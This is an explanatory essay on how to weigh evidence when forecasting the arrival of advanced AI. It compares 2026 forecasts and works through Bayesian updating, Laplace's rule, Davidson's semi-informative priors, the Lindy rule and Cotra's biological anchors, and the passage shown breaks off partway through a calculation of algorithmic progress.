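# How to weigh narrow and broad evidence when forecasting advanced AI

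## What is being forecast and how evidence changes a forecast

Forecasting advanced AI means assigning probabilities to the dates when machines might reach a given level of ability. The level that gets the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. The date matters because it determines how long developers and regulators have to solve the safety problems. Informed people disagree about it by decades, even though they read the same papers and test results.

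That disagreement arises partly because forecasters start from different estimates and partly because they disagree about what counts as evidence. Some of it is only apparent, because people who say "AGI" are often forecasting different things.

### Forecasts from 2026 and their targets

Four sets of forecasts give an idea of the range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers its expert panel gave in April and May. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) in November for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In September, AI Impacts, which has polled machine-learning researchers since 2016, released answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives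 the main figures. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results.

| Source | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
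| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Machines can automate every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | A system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training | 22.3% of respondents: exists already; 24.3%: within two years |

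A Superhuman AI Researcher need only be good at AI research, whereas the panel's AGI has to beat a strong professional in every desk occupation at a capped price. The Institute also asked its panelists when more than half of them would *agree* that such a system exists, which could easily happen some time after the system does. (In a footnote it words the target differently again, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

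Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Their group agreed on a condition like this only in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that, until then, the group's supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some members were assuming none. A forecaster who expects governments to intervene could agree with them entirely about the technology and still forecast a much later year.

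The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart but come from the same survey, so different evidence is unlikely to explain the gap. If machines did every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably take over every occupation too. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but suspects that definitions and question wording account for some of it. A change of wording may therefore shift a forecast by half a century, so anyone comparing two forecasts should first check how the questions were worded.

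However, definitions can't explain the whole spread. The AI Futures Project also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On ability alone, that is a higher bar than the panel's 90th percentile, so we would expect it to come later. Yet the group gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's median expert gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century.

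Some of this is due to timing, because the panel answered before METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, reported on its investigation of the AI company Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded after 11 weeks with the company's internal data that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up came from its own AI helping with the research. Eli Lifland's median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of this report.

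But people who have read the report disagree too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of reaching the same milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the best evidence is data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He reads those data as showing that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

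### A timeline is a distribution over dates

A single year is a poor summary of any of these views. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated capability arrives, including some probability that it never arrives. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the capability is as likely as not to have arrived, and it can mislead when the forecast is conditional.

The Institute's panel shows how. Its median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and then, supposing that it does, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition and leaves 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On these figures the point at which AGI becomes as likely as not falls in the late 2050s, well after the 2050 of the headline. (This is rough arithmetic, because the median answers to separate questions need not come from the same people.)

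Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that roughly half of the variation in the same panel's earlier forecasts, across all questions, came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Two experts whose medians are twenty years apart may therefore each assign substantial probability to the other's dates.

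### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

Take a claim H, such as "AGI arrives by 2039", and an observation E. The prior is the probability of H before the forecaster takes E into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Write the same equation for not-H, divide one by the other, and P(E) cancels:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not-}H)}$$

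The odds form of Bayes' rule is posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a forecaster takes the panel's 20% chance of AGI by 2039 as a prior, then observes evidence that is four times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't (a likelihood ratio of 4). Odds of 1 to 4 become 4 to 4, or 50%. A colleague who started at 2% has odds of 1 to 49, which the same evidence raises to 4 to 49, or about 7.5%. The colleague would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49 to reach 50%.

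These two agree completely about how strong the evidence from the observation is. They started 18 percentage points apart and ended more than 40 points apart, although the ratio between their odds stayed at about 12. So shared evidence does not necessarily bring forecasters closer together, at least not quickly. At the AI Futures Project, Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo share a model and much of their evidence, but a reader of the August update pointed out that their medians had not moved closer together. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". The cause may be their priors or the different values they enter into the model.

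When estimating a likelihood ratio, it is easy to consider only one of the two probabilities being compared. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that some researchers at AI companies expect, by 2029, an Automated Coder (AI so useful for writing software that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it). The group reasons that if nobody at the companies expected this, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some researchers do is some evidence for it, though far from conclusive.

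Finding some people who expect the milestone by 2029 should raise a forecast much less than finding none should lower it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of finding some is 0.99 if the milestone is coming by 2029 and 0.7 if it is not, since a large industry will nearly always contain some optimists. Finding them gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and raises a 20% prior to 26%. Finding none would give a ratio of 0.01 to 0.3, or 1 to 30, and cut the same prior to under 1%.

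The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if a claim is true than if it is false, not on how surprising it is. Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that then occurred. If a forecaster thinks such an event is 4% likely whether or not AGI is near, seeing it should not change their forecast of when AGI will arrive. But suppose they give a 20% chance that AGI is near, and think the event is 12% likely if it is and 2% likely if it isn't. The event is still 4% likely overall, but it is six times as likely if AGI is near, so seeing it should raise the 20% to 60%.

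The ratio also depends on what the forecaster has already counted. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) that he made only minor changes after METR's report because he had made the major ones earlier. He already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying, and he saw the report as consistent with it, so METR's confirmation was roughly what he expected. The posterior from one observation becomes the prior for the next, so each new ratio has to take the earlier evidence as given. Otherwise, the forecaster counts the same fact twice.

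Claims about dates add another complication, because "not by 2039" covers everything from 2040 to never, and an observation may fit some of those outcomes much better than others. The table starts from the panel's unconditional figures, but the likelihoods are invented.

| AGI arrives | Prior | Probability of the observation | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 40% |
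| 2040–2065 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 40% |
| Later or never | 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 | 20% |

Each posterior is the row's product divided by 0.40, the sum of the products. The likelihood ratio for "by 2039" is 0.8 to 0.3, or about 2.7, where 0.3 is the average likelihood in the two later rows, weighted by their priors. Suppose a second forecaster also gives 20% to "by 2039" but puts the other 80% entirely on "later or never". The ratio is then 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, and the posterior is 50%. The two forecasters accept the same likelihoods but disagree about how strongly the observation favours an early date, because they distribute the other 80% differently.

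### Narrow and broad evidence

Narrow evidence is the observation of a specific sign that, on the forecaster's theory, appears only when advanced AI is close. METR's finding about Anthropic is narrow evidence for anyone who thinks, as the AI Futures Project does, that AGI will come from AI speeding up AI research. (Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, as Rodriguez notes, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.) The finding is not narrow evidence on every theory. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of respondents thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and someone who thinks so would wait for that breakthrough, however fast existing methods improve.

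Broad evidence is general evidence about machine reasoning and progress, such as performance across many tasks, trends, and investment. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score computed from many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project put it at 161 in August 2026, rising by 15 points a year. A fast rise is somewhat more probable if AGI is near than if it is far off, although nobody thinks a particular value of the index shows that AGI is imminent. Forecasters disagree about whether this difference in probability should change a timeline.

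The width of a forecast's distribution is separate from the kind of evidence behind it. A timeline that spreads over many decades is therefore better called *wide*, as opposed to *concentrated*, than "broad", the word writers on this subject often use. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, found in August that the group's model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, citing, among other things, unknown factors outside the model. That moved probability to later dates without changing which kinds of evidence he accepts. Likewise, a forecaster who counts only narrow evidence might be confident that the missing breakthrough is fifty years off, or might have no idea when it will come.

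The distinction between inside and outside views is separate from the one between narrow and broad evidence. Daniel Kahneman and his collaborators used "inside view" for predicting from the details of the case at hand and "outside view" for predicting from how similar cases have turned out. Lifland takes the inside view when he runs a detailed model of AI progress, and the outside view when he then moves the model's forecast later because models of this kind tend to contain undiscovered mistakes. He did the same with the group's previous model, choosing 2030 for a superhuman coder when the model gave December 2028. In August, before METR's report, he thought 2030 was looking more accurate. Broad evidence can be used in either view. For example, the leading AI company's revenue is broad evidence, and it is a direct input to the detailed model.

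An outside view requires choosing which past cases count as similar, and that choice can reverse the direction of the correction. Lifland uses earlier models and their hidden errors as the comparison, which supports later dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly all had underestimated it, which supports earlier dates.

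## Setting a prior from base rates

The simplest outside view of AGI considers only how long people have been trying to build it. This is crude, but it gives forecasters a starting probability that doesn't depend on any benchmark or company announcement. However, a few seemingly minor technical choices can move that probability from under 3% to 40% for the same ten-year period.

### Laplace's rule of succession

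The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first day. Updating on N sunrises then gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for the next one. This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without. Without those two days, the fraction would be 1, and we would be certain of the next sunrise even after just three mornings.

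After n failures and no successes, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next trial. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI software that costs no more than a human doing the same work. Most people date the field of AI from a conference at Dartmouth in 1956. If every calendar year since then is a failed trial, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance for 2021 was then 1 in 66, and the chance by the end of 2036 was about 20%.

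Davidson thinks 20% is too high because the rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The early figures also depend on the arbitrary choice of one year as the length of a trial. With one-month trials, the chance within ten years becomes 99%, and with two-year trials it is 83%.

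The trouble comes from assuming that all values of the unknown chance are equally likely. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that this makes a value between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, yet many real processes rarely succeed. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* concludes that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, and recommends a lower probability for the first step, based on similar cases or common sense.

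In the discussion under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson's summary of his work, a commenter defends the rule by noting that the participants at Dartmouth were "gloriously optimistic". Davidson accepts this as some reason for a higher starting probability, but not one as high as 50%. Even in his list of some of the best examples of fast technological progress, the average time to reach the milestone was more than 50 years, and the list left out the projects that failed.

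### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method and lets the forecaster choose the assumptions.

| Input | Meaning | Laplace's rule, applied to AGI | Davidson's preferred values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | The unit of effort that might produce AGI | One calendar year | A calendar year, or a 1% increase in research or computing |
| First-trial probability, p | The chance that the very first trial succeeds | 1/2 | 1/1000 to 1/100 per year, with 1/300 as the central value |
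| Virtual successes, v | How strongly p resists change as failures accumulate | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Start date | The point from which failures count | 1956 | Mainly 1956, with some weight on later dates |

Virtual successes are the successes in the imaginary trials that a forecaster "watches" before the start date. With p = 1/300 and v = 1, there was one success in 300 imaginary trials. In general there were v successes in v/p trials. After n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is again the plain fraction:

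$$P(\text{success on the next trial})=\frac{v}{v/p+n}$$

If p = 1/100 and 50 years of research fail, setting v = 0.1 lowers the annual chance to 1/600. Davidson finds this far too large a change, since 50 failures in a row are not surprising if the chance was 1 in 100. With v = 10, the chance falls only to 1/105 after 50 failures and 1/110 after 100, which seems too small a change. With v = 1, it falls to 1/150 after 50 failures and 1/200 after 100, which he finds the most reasonable.

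Setting v = 1 also makes the arithmetic easy. The chance of failing the next trial is (1/p + n − 1)/(1/p + n). Multiply this by the corresponding fractions for the trials that follow, and everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of at least one success within m further trials is therefore

$$P(\text{success within } m \text{ trials})=\frac{m}{1/p+n+m-1}$$

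With p = 1/300, 64 failures and the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches Davidson's figure. This result is easy to confuse with p, the first-trial probability. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a helpful guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, gives Davidson's best guess for p as 4%, but the report uses 1/300, and 4% is the chance by 2036. Entering p = 4% into the formula would give about 15%.

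### Three priors for the ten years after 2026

Moving the calculation forward to the end of 2026, and assuming AGI has not arrived by then, gives 70 failed years since 1956, or 14 since 2012, and a forecast covering the ten years from 2027 to 2036.

| p | Start date | Calculation | Chance of AGI in the ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 1956 | 10/(300 + 70 + 9) | 2.6% |
| 1/2 | 1956 | 10/(2 + 70 + 9) | 12.3% |
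| 1/2 | 2012 | 10/(2 + 14 + 9) | 40% |

The 2.6% is lower than Davidson's 4.2% almost entirely because there are now ten years left until the end of 2036 instead of sixteen. Six more years of failure only lowered the annual chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. For the same reason, a long history of failure is a weak argument for a very low forecast. Someone whose prior gives AGI a 1% chance over the next few decades must have started out thinking it would take many centuries.

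The increase from 12.3% to 40% comes from the start date alone. A start date of 2012 is natural for anyone who thinks serious progress began with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which took off around then. People choose that year now because they know how well deep learning has worked since, but in 2012 there was little reason to treat it as a new starting point for AGI. The choice therefore already uses evidence about AI, and a forecaster who updates on that evidence later would be counting it twice.

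Choosing 2012 raises the probability from 12.3% to 40%. This multiplies the odds by about 4.7, as would an observation with a likelihood ratio of 4.7. If a forecaster starts from 40% and then applies a likelihood ratio of 4.7 for the success of deep learning, the result is 76%, even though the evidence justified only 40%.

Another weakness of the 40% prior is that, applied at the start of its period, it would have given AGI a 93% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. A forecaster can keep a late start date and avoid this by choosing a lower p, but then the date makes little difference. With p = 1/300, starting in 2012 gives 3.1% instead of 2.6%.

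Moving the start date back a long way doesn't change the estimate much either, as long as earlier years get less weight. People have wanted to automate work since ancient times, so the count could start in 5000 BC. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the millennia before 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the chance by 2036 fell from 4.2% to about 3%. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial would have cut the chance to 0.2%, but that treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research.

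The choice of prior also affects how strong the remaining evidence must be to support a given forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose definition of AGI is similar though not identical, in effect gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Extended to 2039, the three priors become 3.4%, 15.5% and 46%. To get from the lowest prior to the panel's figure, everything else we know about AI must have a combined likelihood ratio of about 7 in favour of AGI by that date. The middle prior requires a ratio of only 1.4. The highest requires a ratio of about 0.3, which means the other evidence must count against AGI by then.

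### Choosing p from reference classes

Since p matters more than any other input, Davidson tries to base it on the record of other projects. He asks what value of p would suit each of four reference classes that AGI might belong to, then weights the classes by relevance.

| Reference class | What it suggests for p | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
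| Technologies with a transformative effect on work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson lists 11 successes in the class he trusts most, with a median completion time of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so his conservative estimate gives a field like AI only a 25% chance of reaching its goal within a century. With v = 1, that corresponds to p = 1/300. His optimistic estimate gives it a 50% chance within 50 years, or p = 1/50.

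The 2020 class, which covers the perhaps ten transformative technologies that scientific fields were pursuing that year, checks the whole method. Davidson expected fewer than one in twenty of them to succeed within ten years. If the p he used for AGI implied a great many such inventions when applied to all ten, it would be too high. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, collected by AI Impacts, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

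Davidson takes a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 from all this, with a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He calls each of the arguments fairly weak. Someone else could reasonably get numbers three times higher or lower from the same classes.

The commenter who defended Laplace's rule also pointed out that we call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because researchers have failed to build it for so long. If that failure leads us to choose a lower p, and we then lower the forecast again for the 70 years of failure, we count the same evidence twice. This is the same mistake as with the 2012 start date, except that it makes the forecast too low. Davidson answers that AGI would have seemed highly ambitious in 1956 too, because it would automate nearly all work, and that he struggled to find reference classes supporting a p above 1/50. He also admits that hindsight may have made his range too conservative.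 The effect is probably limited. If an unbiased forecaster in 1956 would have chosen 1/100 instead of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 would be 5.6% instead of 2.6%.

### Counting researchers and computing power instead of years

A calendar year in which a thousand people work on AI should presumably count for less than one in which a hundred thousand do. Davidson therefore tries a second kind of trial, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. Because each trial is a percentage increase, every doubling of total effort has the same chance of producing AGI. This suits someone who doesn't know even roughly how much effort AGI will take.

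Davidson sets the new first-trial probability so that the forecast stays the same for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research from 1930 to 2014. But AI has grown faster, at 11% a year by his preferred estimate, which is based on the number of published papers. At that rate, each year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as it would in an ordinary field. The 64 years to 2020 contain about 159 trials and the next 16 about 40, which gives 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8%. This is nearly twice the calendar-year figure, even though faster growth also means more past failures. For the ten years after 2026, the same growth rates would give 5% instead of 2.6%.

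A trial can also be a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. This definition gives the highest results because computing power has grown fastest. Davidson assumes that the price of computing power will fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and that the cost of the largest training run will rise from about \$4.6 million to somewhere between \$100 million and \$100 billion. To compare computing with research, he uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing.

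| Trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |

These are the chances of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020. Part of the rise in the last row comes from later start dates. The central figure of 15% also uses estimates of the computing done by brains and by evolution, which belong with priors based on a model of what advanced AI requires.

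Davidson combines the different kinds of trial by giving each an initial weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then reduces the weight on versions that implied AGI was likely by 2020. This gives a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100. His low estimate for 2036 is 1%, which assumes p = 1/1000, no computing trials and a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. His high estimate is 18%, which assumes p = 1/100 and puts most of the weight on a start date of 2000.

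The 8% should now be lower because some of the years it covers have passed. Davidson calculated that ruling out AGI until the end of 2025 would reduce it to 4.6%, and he told the commenter that ruling it out until the end of 2028 would reduce it to about 4%. Someone using his central inputs at the end of 2026 should get a figure between those two.

When a forecaster divides weight between priors and shifts it as evidence comes in, starting out less optimistic about AGI can leave them more optimistic later. Suppose they give a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and put the other 80% on Laplace's rule from 1956. Seventy failures in a row are certain if AGI is impossible, but have a probability of only 1 in 71 under Laplace's rule. By the end of 2026, the forecaster should therefore be about 95% sure that AGI is impossible and give it only a 0.7% chance in the next ten years. If they had used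 p = 1/100 instead of Laplace's rule, the failures would have been much less surprising, and that chance would be 3.9%. Davidson offers an example of this kind as a further reason to reject Laplace's rule.

### The Lindy rule

A popular shortcut is to expect the remaining wait for AGI to be as long as the wait so far. This is a version of Lindy's law, the observation that the longer a technology or other non-perishable thing has lasted, the longer it will probably last. Here the thing that has lasted is the absence of AGI. After 70 years without AGI, the rule puts its expected arrival around 2096. If the count starts in 2012 instead, the rule gives a date around 2040.

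"Expect" can refer to the median or the average remaining wait, and the two give different forecasts. If the median remaining wait equals the wait so far, n years, the chance that it ends within m years is m/(n + m), which is 10/80, or 12.5%, for the ten years after 2026. But *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien civilisations might last, states the law in terms of the average remaining lifetime, which it takes to be proportional to the present age. The lifetimes then follow a power law. If the average remaining wait equals the wait so far, the chance that it ends within m years is 1 − (n/(n + m))², which is 23% for the same decade. This forecast is nearly twice as high because a few extremely long waits pull up the average, so most waits have to be shorter to keep the average at n years.

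Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, modified the rule to fix a problem with applying it to events spread over time. For an event that has never happened, their version gives m/(n + m), the same as the median version, whatever the unit of time. For the decade after 2026, that is 12.5%, compared with 12.3% from Laplace's original rule.

The Lindy rule therefore has the same fault as Laplace's, because the time elapsed is its only basis for expecting a long wait. Davidson's example is a month-old building, which nobody should expect to come down a month from now, because most buildings last for decades. The rule becomes roughly right once something has lasted much longer than we first expected, since the time elapsed then outweighs whatever else we knew. Whether AGI has reached that point depends on p. If p was 1/300, the median wait in 1956 was 299 years,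 so 70 years without AGI are unremarkable. The median remaining wait is then 369 years, not the 70 given by the Lindy rule.

### Trials and a technology built by accumulation

An obvious objection is that AI research doesn't seem to work like a series of yearly trials, each with the same chance of producing AGI. Researchers build on earlier work, and there was essentially no chance of AGI in 1957, when most of the necessary steps had yet to be taken.

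Davidson agrees that the assumption is false, but argues that it makes little difference to the result. He tested a model in which AGI needs several independent achievements, each with its own prior, and kept the chance of AGI within the first hundred years unchanged. This lowered the probability in the early years and raised it in later ones. With p = 1/300 in the original model, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. He also simulated a model in which researchers must complete the steps in order. After about 50 years, its annual probabilities were within a factor of two of the original model's.

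One can also drop the trials and treat the formula as a wide distribution over the number of years that AGI will take. The forecast then depends partly on the shape of that distribution. If the chance in every year stayed at 1/300 however many failures there had been, the probability of AGI by 2036 would be 5.2% instead of 4.2%. With 1/100, it would be 15% instead of 8.9%, a larger gap but still less than a factor of two. Davidson says that his argument on this point is not watertight, but these differences are small compared with the effect of choosing a different p.

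However, the models agree only because they leave out how much of the work is finished. They are consistent with only one step remaining. If we knew that three independent achievements were still missing, and applied Laplace's rule to each, counting from 1956, the chance of completing all three in the ten years after 2026 would be 12.3% cubed, or about 0.2%. Independence is a strong assumption, though. It means that even if we had solved 997 out of 1,000 problems quickly, we would have learned nothing about how hard the last three are.

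The objection is right that the state of the field matters, and a prior of this kind gives too much probability to the next few years if today's systems are clearly far from AGI. But how much work remains is evidence about AI, which the forecaster can apply after setting the prior. Including it in the prior as well would count it twice.

### Choosing the reference class to suit the answer

The other serious objection is that anyone can get the prior they want by choosing the right comparisons. Davidson's reviewers suggested several he hadn't used, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time between conceiving a technology and building it (for flight, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers). He says he is not sure what values of p these would give. They would presumably be lower than his, and a list of famous engineering successes would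 give higher ones.

He responds by using several classes that suggest different values of p, and by publishing the inputs so that readers can substitute their own. The答 estimate still depends on judgement, but readers can see how much. If we count calendar years from 1956, p = 1/1000 gives 0.9% for the ten years after 2026, and p = 1/50, the highest value he thinks anyone could easily justify, gives 7.8%. The choice of reference class can therefore change the answer about eightfold. Getting anywhere near 40% would require a much later start date or a p that none of his classes supports.

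A related worry is that the method would assign a non-negligible probability to absurd events, such as the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that the inputs would be different. No serious scientific field is looking for the stone, people searched for it for centuries without success, and most experts think it is impossible, whereas human beings show that general intelligence can exist. The choice of reference class is therefore how the method distinguishes AGI from the stone.

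The method has not been tested. Davidson suggested listing the technologies that people in 1920 thought would be important in the twentieth century and checking whether his approach would have assigned sensible probabilities to those technologies, but he left this for future research.

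## Setting a prior from a model of what advanced AI requires

A base rate depends on how long people have been trying to build AGI and leaves out what building it would take. The alternative is to assume that advanced AI needs a certain amount of something measurable, estimate how fast that thing is becoming available, and work out when there will be enough.

The best-known attempt to set a prior this way is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which her colleague Holden Karnofsky defines in *Forecasting Transformative AI* as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". This definition is based on AI's impact rather than its abilities, although much of the later debate treats transformative AI as AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra treats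 computing power as the key bottleneck, so she uses the date when enough of it becomes affordable to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

### How much computation

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one step of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP. Nobody knew how many FLOP training a transformative model would take, but evolution had produced one general intelligence, so Cotra used facts about brains and evolution as reference points, or anchors.

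Half of her six anchors involve training a neural network roughly as powerful as a human brain, using the methods of 2020. The computation needed is

$$\text{Training FLOP}=F\times H\times KP^{\alpha}$$

F is the computation the network performs per second of experience, which Cotra put at about $10^{16}$ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, which she put at about $3\times10^{14}$. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of learning episodes the network needs. K and α come from research on how data requirements grow with network size. With α at about 0.8, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many episodes.

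H is the length of an episode in seconds, and it was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A network learning to write grammatical English can get feedback after every word, but for one learning how to pick up new skills, it may take months to find out whether an attempt has worked. H multiplies everything else in the formula, so going from one second to one year multiplies the requirement by about 30 million.

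| Anchor | Computation needed to train a transformative model | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times what a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with episodes of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A network as powerful as the others, but with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with episodes of hours or days | 30% |
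| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with episodes of months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | As much as the nervous systems of all our ancestors performed | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | 10% |

The median requirement ranges from about $10^{31}$ FLOP for short horizons to $10^{38}$ for long ones. To estimate evolution's computation, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode worm. A population of $10^{21}$ of these ancestors, each performing $10^4$ FLOP a second for $10^{16}$ seconds, gives a total of $10^{41}$ FLOP.

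The weights are judgements. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the amount of compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but could see how someone else might say one in three. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was enough.

### When that much becomes affordable

Cotra then forecast how fast the price of computing would fall, how much companies would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Multiplying the three growth rates gives the growth of *effective compute*, the computing power available, adjusted for how efficiently researchers can use it.

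Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Her conservative inputs gave a median of about 2090, and her aggressive ones about 2040. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. She said this came mostly from further thought and conversation rather than events in the world, so the twelve-year change doesn't measure how much AI had progressed in the preceding two years.

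One advantage of a model over a base rate is that other people can check its inputs one at a time. For example, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency with those of forecasters in a tournament.

### The input that was most wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander asks why a report that got so much right about AI gave a date that now looks about twenty years too late. He relies on a report card by John Crox, who compared Davidson's 2023 version of the report's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and projections for later years.

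Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices. They left out the increasing length of training runs, which made a modest difference. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, where they expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's figure was 200%, a tripling.

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's OpenAI study of image recognition, which Davidson also used. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, equivalent to an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two or three years. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a standard image test, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model, which might also require solving several separate problems. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main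 component.

Alexander thinks the study was a poor guide because matching an old image classifier is an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains there. Efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, such as building the most advanced AI.

A simplified calculation shows how much this mattered. Suppose effective compute grows at a constant rate from 2020 and has to increase by about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which is Alexander's estimate.

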